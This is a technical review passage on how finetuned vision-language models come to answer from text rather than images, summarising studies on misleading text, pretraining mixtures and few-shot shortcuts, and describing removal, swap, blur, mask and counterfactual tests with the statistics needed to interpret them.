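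In *Reading What Images Imply*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) finetuned six open VLMs on the same 100 images to describe the attitudes of people in a photograph and draw boxes around the evidence, such as a smile. Qwen3.5-9B's score for describing attitudes rose from 45.3 to 63.3 out of 100, but its accuracy at finding the region that matches a given phrase fell from 47.6% to 45.9%. A model may therefore learn how annotators phrase their answers without getting better at locating the evidence. But region accuracy fell slightly in only three of the six models and rose in the other three. All the tests supplied the image, so they don't show what the models would have answered without it.

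### When a description contradicts the image

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, did find that more finetuning data made a model depend less on text. They studied a different source of error, misleading text in the input. They took 5,500 questions from four tasks: everyday photographs (VQAv2), scanned documents (DocVQA), mathematical figures (MathVista), and web pages whose brand the model had to identify. Each question came in three versions, with added text that supported the right answer (matching), supported a wrong one (corrupted), or had nothing to do with the question (irrelevant). For example, the corrupted text for a pizza with green pepper described broccoli florets. The prompt included a warning that the text might be wrong.

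To measure which input a model followed, Deng and colleagues first recorded its answer from the image alone and its answer from the text alone, and kept the questions on which these differed. They then gave the model both inputs. If p_text and p_image are the shares of answers that agreed with the text-only and the image-only answer, the text preference ratio is

TPR = p_text / (p_text + p_image).

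The table gives the results with corrupted text for all ten VLMs, which date from around 2024.

| Model | VQAv2 accuracy without added text → with corrupted text | TPR, VQAv2 | TPR, DocVQA | TPR, MathVista | TPR, brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% → 68.2% | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 70.8% | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% → 51.6% | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% |
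| Claude Haiku | 50.1% → 25.5% | 83% | 48% | 77% | 6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% → 50.8% | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% → 49.3% | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| Phi3.5 | 75.7% → 35.2% | 74% | 41% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% → 42.9% | 68% | 83% | 68% | 23% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0% → 37.6% | 74% | 87% | 81% | 41% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% → 28.7% | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

Most of the open models followed the text more often than the image, although the image alone was usually enough to answer correctly. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can understate how much corrupted text lowers accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% on VQAv2 but lost 35 points of accuracy, presumably because the corrupted text often led it to an answer that matched neither source.

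Several other factors changed the ratio. It fell as the language model in LLaVA-NeXT grew, and it rose in Phi3.5 when the text came before the image. Text relevant to the question had more influence than clearly irrelevant text. Instructions made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% with instructions to focus on the text and 14.2% with instructions to focus on the image. Models followed the text most when they were confident from the text alone and unsure from the image alone. Finetuning on a text shortcut can produce such confidence. In the video experiment, the finetuned model's uncertainty over the options was only 16% of the maximum without the video.

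Deng and colleagues then finetuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B with LoRA for three passes over 1,000 examples. The set contained equal numbers of text-only examples, ordinary image questions, and image questions with matching, corrupted and irrelevant text. Accuracy with corrupted text rose from 28.7% to 71.3% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 50.8% to 82.7% for Qwen2-VL, but both models lost about 5 points with matching text and 1 to 2 points with no added text. Models finetuned without the text-only examples could start to reject all added text, including helpful text.

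All the training questions came from VQAv2, but the benefit partly extended to the other tasks. For LLaVA-NeXT, average accuracy over the three kinds of added text rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on brands and from 51.1% to 56.2% on documents, but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on mathematical figures.

As the amount of finetuning data increased, reliance on corrupted text fell from 58% to 25%, while reliance on matching text stayed about the same. This doesn't establish that having little data causes models to ignore the image, because the added data included examples whose correct answer contradicts the text. If the mixture stayed constant, these examples made up a fifth of every addition, so a larger dataset also gave the model more training in disregarding incorrect text. To isolate the effect of quantity, an experiment would have to keep the number of such examples fixed and add only ordinary questions.

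The result with 1,000 examples is more informative for someone with little data. About 200 examples with misleading text, in a small and varied set, were enough to change which input the models followed. So a small finetuning set doesn't have to teach a model to ignore the image, as long as it includes examples where following the text gives the wrong answer.

### Image-text pairs in pretraining

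A released VLM has trained on many image-text pairs before anyone finetunes it. *Training Vision-Language Models with Less Bimodal Supervision* (Segal, Bogin and Berant, 2022) investigated how many such pairs a model needs. Its model had an older design, in which two small layers joined an image encoder (ViT-Base) to a text encoder (RoBERTa-Base) and a classifier picked the answer. The two encoders had been pretrained separately. The researchers finetuned this model on a task either directly or after training it on up to 3 million captioned images from the web.

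The captioned images made little difference on two tasks. They raised the model's score from 69.5% to 70.7% on VQAv2, and from 53.6% to 56.1% on GQA, whose questions a program generated from human descriptions of each scene. The scores still depended on the images in the tasks themselves. When the image encoder started from random weights, the model reached only 54.2% on VQAv2 and 44.3% on GQA.

In NLVR2, by contrast, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Without training on captioned images, the model scored at chance. With 1% of the 3 million image-caption pairs, or about 30,000, it scored 67.3%. It scored 70.2% with 5% and 74.3% with all of them, so the first 1% raised the score far more than the rest did.

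The tasks contrast partly because NLVR2 is harder, since it requires a model to compare a sentence with two images at once. The amount of finetuning data may also contribute. VQAv2 and GQA each have 1.1 million finetuning questions, from which a model also learns to relate text to images, while NLVR2 has 107,000 examples. When Segal and colleagues reduced the finetuning data for VQAv2 and GQA, pretraining on at least 5% of the captioned images helped more than it had with the full finetuning set. Pretraining pairs and finetuning examples can thus partly replace each other, which is a reason to count them separately.

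NLVR2 is balanced so that the sentence alone does not help predict the answer. A model that relied only on the sentence and a model that had learned nothing from either input would both score at chance, so the chance score is not clear evidence that the model preferred the text.

The text paired with each image also mattered. Segal and colleagues replaced the captions with lists of labels generated by another system. The model then reached 68.0% on NLVR2 with up to 15 labels per image and 67.8% with up to three, but only 52.6% with one. After training on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with one label each, it performed at chance. A single label identifies an object but doesn't train the model to relate several objects to a sentence.

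Today's VLMs have already been pretrained on image-text pairs, so finetuning them on a small set of ordinary photographs shouldn't leave them in the position this model was in on NLVR2. They may come closer to it on images that were rare in pretraining, such as ultrasound scans or X-rays of welds, where finetuning would have to teach the relation between image and text as well as the task.

### How much text comes before the images

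The imbalance between text and images in pretraining could also affect how a model uses images. Deng and colleagues support this idea with a theorem about a model trained on N text examples and M examples with images. Their upper bound on the expected loss for image examples contains the term

N / (N + M) · ε,

where ε is the largest possible difference between the model's expected losses on the two kinds of data. The bound for text examples has M in the numerator instead. If 99 of every 100 examples are text, the factors are 0.99 for image examples and 0.01 for text examples. Doubling both N and M leaves this term unchanged, so it depends on the ratio and not on the count. A separate term in both bounds shrinks as the total grows.

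An upper bound only limits how large the loss can be, so it doesn't prove that the imbalance makes models favour text. The theorem also assumes that the model trains on all the examples together, whereas developers usually train the language model first.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, reports experiments on both the ratio and the order. The main experiments used a model with 2.3 billion parameters that learned to generate images and answer questions about them. The researchers finetuned it on about 7 million instruction examples before testing it on visual questions.

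Increasing the share of text first raised and then lowered the average score on visual questions. With a total of a trillion training tokens, going from 10% to 70% text raised the score from 32.7 to 38.1, even though the tokens devoted to understanding images fell from 450 billion to 150 billion. At 90% text, the score fell to 35.8. In these runs the model trained on text and images together, and up to a point it could use what it learned from text to answer visual questions.

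The order of training mattered too. The researchers first trained the model on text alone, for between 0 and 800 billion tokens, and then on an equal mix of text and images, for a total of again a trillion tokens. The longer the text-only stage, the worse the model became at answering visual questions and generating images. But a longer text-only stage also left fewer tokens for images, from 500 billion with no such stage to 100 billion with the longest.

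*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* examines the effect inside the model by giving every version the same 200-billion-token mixed stage after its text-only stage. As the text-only stage got longer, the layers reserved for images produced smaller outputs, both during training and during use. The vectors for the tokens that mark where an image begins and ends also got shorter, and a smaller share of attention went to the image. The paper calls this "vision laziness". The layers reserved for images started from random weights in every run, so their earlier training cannot explain the difference.

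These magnitudes and attention values don't directly measure how much the image affects the answer. For instance, later layers can amplify a small output. The comparison also changes the proportion of image tokens along with the training order, since images made up half of the training tokens in the version with no text-only stage and a tenth in the version with the longest text-only stage.

A larger experiment compared two versions of a model trained on the same number of image tokens. The model had 13.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion were active for each token, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens in total. The version trained on images from the start averaged 41.4 on visual questions, and the version trained on images only after 60% of training averaged 40.7. Since the late start lowered the average by only 0.7 points, the large declines in the smaller model's scores were probably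 due largely to its having fewer image tokens.

Text-only pretraining also seems to help. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of text. They then added a pretrained image encoder and trained every model on the same 1 million image captions, followed by the same 3.5 million instruction examples, about 2 million of which had images. Models with more text pretraining generally did better on visual questions.

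The two sets of results are compatible. Han and colleagues held the image training constant and stopped at 100 billion text tokens, half as many as in the shortest text-only stage in the later paper. A stronger language model can also raise a score through better reasoning or guessing, without using the image more.

Han and colleagues also removed different kinds of image examples from the instruction set. Removing examples that required perception lowered scores most on general questions and on reading text and charts, while removing examples that required reasoning had smaller effects. The perception cut was three times as large (1.8 million examples against 0.6 million), but the result still fits the idea that a language model can learn much of its reasoning from text but needs examples with images to learn to pick out visual detail, and a small finetuning set has few of these.

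### When the shortcut is in the image

Finetuning on little data can also make a model learn too much from the image. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core in *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning*. These models classify images rather than write answers. One encoder turns the image into a vector, and another turns a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into a vector. The model then picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The researchers finetuned on sets of 5 or 25 images, with one or five images for each of five classes. The images showed crop diseases, land seen from satellites, skin lesions and chest X-rays.

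Let fᵢ be the vector of image i and tᵢ the text vector of its class, both of length 1. The probability of class j is

pᵢⱼ = exp(fᵢ·tⱼ / τ) / Σₘ exp(fᵢ·tₘ / τ),

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model distinguishes between classes. Finetuning minimises the cross-entropy loss on these probabilities. A small training step with learning rate η moves fᵢ by (η/τ)(tᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼtⱼ), which is towards its own class text and away from the average of the class texts, weighted by their current probabilities. The paper's theorem follows from applying this to two images, i and k. Their similarity changes by approximately

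(η/τ) [fₖ·tᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ fₖ·tⱼ + fᵢ·tₖ − Σⱼ pₖⱼ fᵢ·tⱼ].

Suppose there are two classes, and every image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own class text and 0.20 with the other, which gives probabilities of, say, 0.6 and 0.4. For two images of the same class, each half of the bracket is 0.30 − (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.04, so the bracket is 0.08 and the images move closer together. For two images of different classes, the bracket is −0.08 and they move apart. The theorem guarantees the first effect whenever each image is most similar to its own class text. The researchers established the second effect empirically, in 200 finetuning runs.

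Training to match images with texts therefore also sorts the images among themselves. Zhang, Zou and colleagues argue that this visual learning is a shortcut, because it can lower the loss without improving the match between image and text. To test this, they saved the model at each stage of finetuning, then trained each saved copy further with a purely visual loss, which replaces the text vectors with learned weights for each class. This extra training lowered the original image-text loss at every stage, even though it ignored the texts.

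They then tried to restrain visual learning with an "anti-visual" loss,

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(fᵢ·w′ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·w′ⱼ / τ)],

where N is the number of images. This has the same form as the visual loss, but each w′ is the vector of a randomly chosen training image. The loss thus pulls images towards random partners, which makes it harder for the classes to form separate clusters. In the full method it has a small weight and applies only in the first 150 of 250 passes over the data.

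On skin lesions with five images per class, CLIP's accuracy was 52.2% after ordinary finetuning, 51.9% with extra visual learning and 55.4% with the anti-visual loss. PE-Core's was 59.4%, 49.4% and 60.6%, respectively. The researchers also measured how far the validation loss would fall if they shifted all the image vectors and all the text vectors towards or away from each other. It should fall only a little in a well-matched model. For CLIP on skin lesions, it could fall by 0.41 after ordinary finetuning, 0.63 with extra visual learning and 0.19 with the anti-visual loss. Accuracy on satellite images stayed at 93.3%.

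With one image per class, the anti-visual loss raised CLIP's average accuracy over the four datasets from 56.1% to 57.6%. Adding a second loss, which gradually aligns the similarities between images with those between class texts, raised it to 58.3%. Applying the anti-visual loss only in the last 150 passes gave an average of 56.0%, no better than without it, so the model evidently needs visual learning later in training. Part of the benefit may also come from the random partners acting as noise, which can slow overfitting on a set of five images whatever the model is learning.

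These findings don't justify restraining visual learning in a VLM that ignores the image. In CLIP-type classification, the list of class texts is the same for every image. A model that ignored the image would give every example the same answer, so the training loss forces it to use the image, and any shortcut has to lie in the visual features. A VLM that writes answers also receives a question, which changes from example to example and may predict the answer, and its language model has a text prior. Such a model can lower its loss without using the image, and a loss that makes images harder to tell apart could make it rely on the text even more. In both kinds of model, a few examples may not distinguish the relation the user wants the model to learn from an easier one that also lowers the loss.

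## Measuring whether the image is needed and whether it is used

Two tests help explain why a finetuned VLM gives the same answers with and without the image. The first measures how well a model can answer the dataset's questions from the text alone. The second changes the images and checks whether the VLM's answers change as they should. Both tests should be run on the VLM before and after finetuning, with the same questions, prompts and settings, because the released model may already have ignored the image.

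### Auditing the dataset with a text-only model

The quickest check is to ask a language model the questions without the images. This finds questions that the model can answer from what it already knows, but it misses patterns that a model could learn from the dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that finds both.

They divide a dataset at random into five parts, called folds. Using LoRA, they finetune Qwen2-7B, a language model that takes only text, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds. The finetuned model then answers the questions in the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score s(x) from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the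 answer is. The average of s(x) is a text-only baseline for the dataset. The quantity

Δ = average score after training on the other folds − average score before training

separates what the model learned from the dataset from what it already knew.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
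| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Without training, Qwen2-7B did no better than guessing on either MMStar or the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, a difference the quick audit would have missed. The opposite happened with MMMU, where training barely improved Qwen2-7B but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably from general knowledge.

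The first two benchmarks have simple answer patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that offer it. A VLM finetuned on similar data learns such patterns. Brown and colleagues finetuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video, but it also rose from 25.9 to 44.7 without the video, so the 20-point gain with the video doesn't show that the model's spatial understanding improved by that much.

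The audit took only 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench. With a small dataset, the main difficulty is noise. If the text-only model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. How the folds are made also matters more with a small dataset. Questions about the same image belong in the same fold, because otherwise the text-only model can learn facts about that image from the other questions. When Brown and colleagues grouped VSI-Bench by scene, the score of a simpler diagnostic (a random forest, which combines many decision trees) fell from 43.0 to 38.8, although Qwen2-7B's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0. Two images with the same question and opposite answers also belong in the same fold. Otherwise the text-only model trains on one and learns the wrong answer to the other, and its score can fall below chance.

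Cross-validation mainly finds patterns that recur throughout the dataset. To check for incidental correlations, one can also train the text-only model on the whole training set and compare its accuracy there with its held-out accuracy.

The scores of individual questions are less reliable than the average. The random forest and the finetuned language model picked out largely different questions for removal. Automatic pruning with the forest's scores still worked on VSI-Bench as a whole. After it removed 54% of the questions, having the video raised the finetuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score by 14.1 to 14.7 points, compared with about 12 after random removal. On MMMU, pruning with the language model's scores worked no better than random removal.

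People find it hard to judge whether a question can be answered without its image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) measured annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 when annotators had both the image and the text, and 0.63 when they had only the text. Models also differ in the answers they choose without an image. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, compared six models and found that any two agreed less than 80% of the time. The quick audit is therefore worth running on the model to be finetuned, as well as on a general text-only model.

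A low text-only score does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. A stronger text-only model might find more patterns, and no text-only model can find a shortcut in the images themselves, such as the colour of the workbench.

### Removing the image

Each test of the VLM changes the image and keeps the question fixed. In the table, a false alarm is a result that suggests the model ignores the image when it actually uses it.

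| Test | What it can detect | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image or replace it with a blank one | Correct answers that don't require the image | The model's default answer happens to be right | Neglect in a model that answers differently, or declines, whenever the image is missing |
| Swap in another example's image | Whether answers follow the image's content | The original answer is also right for the new image | Reliance on something that merely accompanies the answer, such as the camera angle |
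| Blur or mask the image | Which details or regions affect the answer | Enough evidence remains | Neglect in a model that changes its answer because the picture looks unusual |
| Use a counterfactual pair | Whether the decisive detail determines the answer | The edit is unclear or too small to make out | Neglect on questions for which no pair exists |

There is more than one way to remove the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and finetuned versions of it on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. The models were given the real image, no image, a uniform grey image, or the real image with its patches shuffled. Other researchers had trained two of the finetuned versions on about 23,000 medical questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They trained one version on questions with images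 and the other on questions without.

| Model | Real image | No image | Grey image | Shuffled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 34.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| Finetuned on text-only questions | 56.3% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| Finetuned on questions with images | 58.8% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

The conclusion about the last model depends on how the image is taken away. Finetuning reduced the image's benefit from 22 points to 4 when the baseline is no image, but only from 13.0 to 12.5 when it is a grey image. This may be because the original model often declined to answer or gave an unusable answer when it received no image, and finetuning taught it to choose an option anyway. The 54.8% shows that many of these questions don't require an image, but not that the finetuned model uses the image less when it has one.

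It therefore helps to try more than one replacement, and to count refusals and unusable answers separately from wrong ones. The comparison should also use only the final answer, not the whole response. When Zafar and colleagues shuffled the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never gave the same whole response, because it worded its explanations differently, but its final answer stayed the same 52% of the time.

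The wording of the instructions can also change the result. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of images they had not been given, on average for more than 60% of the questions. They scored markedly lower when told that there was no image and that they should guess. The prompt should therefore be the same with and without the image.

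Even under identical conditions, a model can give the same answer with and without the image for more than one reason. It may recognise a yellow banana in the photograph but would also have answered "yellow" without it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats comparing the two answers as a proxy, since the output alone does not show how the model arrived at it.

### Swapping the image: an audit in chest radiography

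A swap replaces the image with another of the same kind, so the model still receives a normal input. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used swaps in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Labelled images are scarce in this field because radiologists have to check them. The researchers tested eight open-weight systems without further finetuning: five VLMs, two text-only language models, and an image-only classifier. Most of the 2,548 yes/no questions were about whether a radiograph showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart.

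Each question came with the original radiograph and with two replacements from other patients. One replacement had the same correct answer as the original, and the other had the opposite one. A model that recognises the finding should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. Among the questions that a system answered correctly on the original image, let K be the percentage of answers it kept after the same-answer swap and C the percentage it changed after the opposite-answer swap. The swap score is

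S = K + C − 100.

A perfect system has K = C = 100, so S = 100. A system that gives every image the same answer has K = 100 and C = 0, so S = 0 whatever that answer is. A system that changes its answers at random, say 15% of the time after either swap, has K = 85 and C = 15, so S = 0 again.

The last column of the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no". It covers only questions that require the image, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

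| System | Kept (K) | Changed (C) | Swap score (S) | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3% | 53.0% |
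| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| RAD-DINO classifier, image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2% | 66.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a VLM finetuned for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B reacted to the image, but it changed its answer about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when the correct answer changed. A single swap with an arbitrary image would have made this look like image use. The other three VLMs followed the image, but they kept about half of their initially correct answers when the new radiograph made the opposite answer correct. All eight systems fell into the same groups on a second dataset, CheXpert.

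Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. The text-only MedGemma-27B had higher overall accuracy than two of the VLMs. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, more than any VLM that used the image. But on the questions that required the image, its balanced accuracy was 10 points below Gemma-4-26B's. Comparing models with doctors can mislead in the same way. On 80 radiographs that all showed the finding, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes", while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. On a balanced set of 200, two of the radiologists scored 82% and 86%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

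The audit also shows a weakness in removal tests. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three VLMs that normally followed the image then answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy was the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. The same model would seem to depend entirely on the image if every finding in the test set were present, and not at all if every finding were absent. When one answer is much more common than the others in a dataset, a removal test may measure little more than whether the model's default answer is the most common correct one.

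A positive swap score means that the answers depend on something in the image, but this may be something that accompanies the finding rather than the finding itself. Two radiographs with opposite labels also differ in other ways, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, which correlates with how ill the patient is. When Lotfinia and colleagues used only replacements taken from the same direction as the original, the four systems whose answers followed the image had swap scores of 16 to 34, compared with 23 to 42 on all the questions.

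The choice of replacement image also matters. Zafar and colleagues swapped each image for a very similar one, which lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. They chose replacements whose recorded answer differed from the original answer. But that recorded answer may belong to a different question, so the original answer could still be right for the new image. The drop on medical benchmarks may therefore be small partly because some swaps didn't change the correct answer. This problem is easy to avoid in a dataset that asks one question about many images. If an inspector has labelled 50 photographs of good parts and 50 of defective ones, each photograph has 50 possible replacements with the opposite answer.

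### Blurring and masking

Blur removes fine detail and keeps the overall composition of the picture. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B on twelve benchmarks with a total of 42,078 examples. They blurred each image at seven increasing strengths, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. An answer counted as persistent only if it matched the answer to the clear image at every strength. If A₁ is the answer to the clear image and A₂ to A₈ are the answers to the blurred ones, persistence requires

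A₁ = A₂ = … = A₈.

An answer that changed and later changed back did not count. This rule excludes many coincidental matches. A model that guessed at random on a yes/no question would match its first answer half the time at a single blur level, but less than 1% of the time at all seven. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 45% of answers matched the original at the strongest blur, and 29% matched it at every blur level.

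| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the clear image | 65.0% | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy with text only | 34.8% | 37.8% | 34.2% |
| Same answer with a greyscale image | 79.6% | 83.4% | 89.6% |
| Same answer with 25%, 50% and 75% of the image masked | 48.1% | 53.4% | 65.0% |
| Same answer at all seven blur levels (average of the benchmarks' rates) | 32.2% | 28.7% | 48.1% |

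A model can use the image and still give the same answer when the image is altered. Most questions don't depend on colour, so even a model that used the image perfectly would keep most of its answers in the greyscale row. A photograph can also be quite blurred and still show enough of the overall scene to tell where it was taken. The text-only accuracy of 34 to 38% includes lucky guesses, since most of the benchmarks offer a few fixed options.

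On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether a photograph contains a certain object, accuracy fell from 92.7% on clear images to 56.8% at the strongest blur. About half of the answers stayed the same at every blur level, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models get credit on this benchmark for answers that don't change when the image loses detail.

A default answer would produce almost the same numbers. Suppose a model is right about 93% of clear images, half of the objects are present, and the model answers "no" whenever an image is too blurred to make anything out. Every "no" it gave to a clear image then stays the same, which is about half of all its answers. These are still 93% correct, while overall accuracy falls to 50%, even though the model used every clear image. The rule protects against independent guesses but not against a constant default,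 which Lotfinia and colleagues found when they replaced radiographs with noise. Counting how often the model gives each answer at the strongest blur is a way to check for such a default.

Blur is more informative when it removes one detail that nothing else in the picture reveals. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, blurred single labels in scientific charts. Annotators checked whether each label could be worked out from the rest of the chart. When it could not, GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that it could not tell in 71%. Yet GPT-5.2 also described the intact charts most accurately, so a model can invent answers when evidence is missing without ignoring evidence that is present.

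Masking part of an image tests whether a model's answer depends on that region. On 452 radiographs, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. Because a black rectangle might change answers wherever it is placed, they also tested one of the same size in a far corner, which changed only 3 to 10% of the answers. A rectangle in a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror position on the other side, changed 10 to 15%. The marked region did affect the answers, but much less than the first set of figures implies.

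These low rates do not necessarily show that the models neglect the image. Two radiologists who read masked radiographs changed only 38% and 13% of their correct answers, and the image-only classifier, which cannot answer from the text, changed 6%. Evidence often remains outside the marked area. Two radiologists who rated 120 of the marked areas judged that only 58 and 47 of them covered the main location of the finding. A mask test therefore requires a reference, ideally a person's answers to the same masked images.

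### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two images, one edited from the other so that the same question has a different correct answer for each. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it gets at most one right. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, such a model scores zero, with no need to estimate its default answer. Both images should count, because a model could pass a test containing only images with unexpected answers by inverting a text-only model's answers.

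Zhou and colleagues used 197 such pairs, for example a photograph of an ostrich and a version edited to give it three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary images but in only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it gave the same answer for the edited image as for the original. A test on the ordinary images alone would have made the model look able to count legs.

This failure could occur because the model encodes the image poorly or because it suppresses visual information it has encoded. Zhou and colleagues probed the model's internal activations and found signs of the correct count in about half of the failures that followed the prior. Someone who can't probe activations can crop the image to the region that determines the answer, enlarge it, and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, the detail was probably too small before, although cropping also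 removes surroundings that may have triggered the expected answer.

How much work it takes to make pairs depends on the type of question. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Google's Gemini models to generate and edit images and reports how many of the images passed a check.

| Property changed | Usable images | Candidates | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|
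| Shape | 120 | 133 | 90% |
| Colour | 120 | 135 | 89% |
| Direction an object faces | 80 | 158 | 51% |
| Position of two objects relative to each other | 80 | 208 | 38% |
| Number of objects | 110 | 302 | 36% |

Generated images may also have a recognisable style. If only the edited image in each pair is synthetic, a model can react to the style instead of the edit. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* deals with this by regenerating the unedited images with the same image model, without changing their content.

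For questions about left and right, mirroring the image is enough to create a pair. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses such pairs and reports similar accuracy on original and mirrored images, so mirroring does not make the task harder. Mirroring is unsuitable where it makes the image abnormal, as in a chest radiograph, where the heart would appear on the wrong side. Many small datasets need no editing, because two real photographs with the same question and different answers can serve as a pair, although they will differ in more than the detail that determines the answer.

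The answer options also need to include one that fits the edited image. In an example from *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), an edit removed the stroller from an image of a woman pushing one, and Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer to "none", which was an option in that test. The paper's main tests keep the original options. If none of them fits the edited image, a model may keep its first answer because it has no better option.

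*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that showing a model both images at once makes the task easier in most but not all cases. A finetuned model will normally receive one image at a time, so the test should present the images separately.

### How many test items are enough

Small datasets usually come with small test sets, and these often cannot settle the question. Suppose a finetuned model answers 142 of 200 test questions correctly with the image (71%) and 136 without it (68%). It gets 122 questions right both ways, 20 only with the image, 14 only without it, and 44 neither way. All the information about the difference is in the 34 questions where the two results disagree. With b = 20, c = 14 and n = 200, the gain from the image is

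d = (b − c) / n = 0.03,

and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(34 − 0.18) / 200 ≈ 0.029.

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 standard errors, or about −3 to +9 points, so the image may be useless or may add as much as nine points. The 34 disagreements don't prove that the model uses the image's content, because a model that answers a little differently whenever any image is present would also produce disagreements, about 17 in each direction. Such a model would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 about 39% of the time.

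A larger test set narrows the interval only slowly. If the proportions stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 720 or more questions. A test would need about 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points. With 2,000, the interval would run from about 1 to 5 points. Even then, the result would not show whether the gain is small because the model ignores the image or because the questions rarely require it. The text alone is enough to answer 68% of them, so the image can add at most 32 points.

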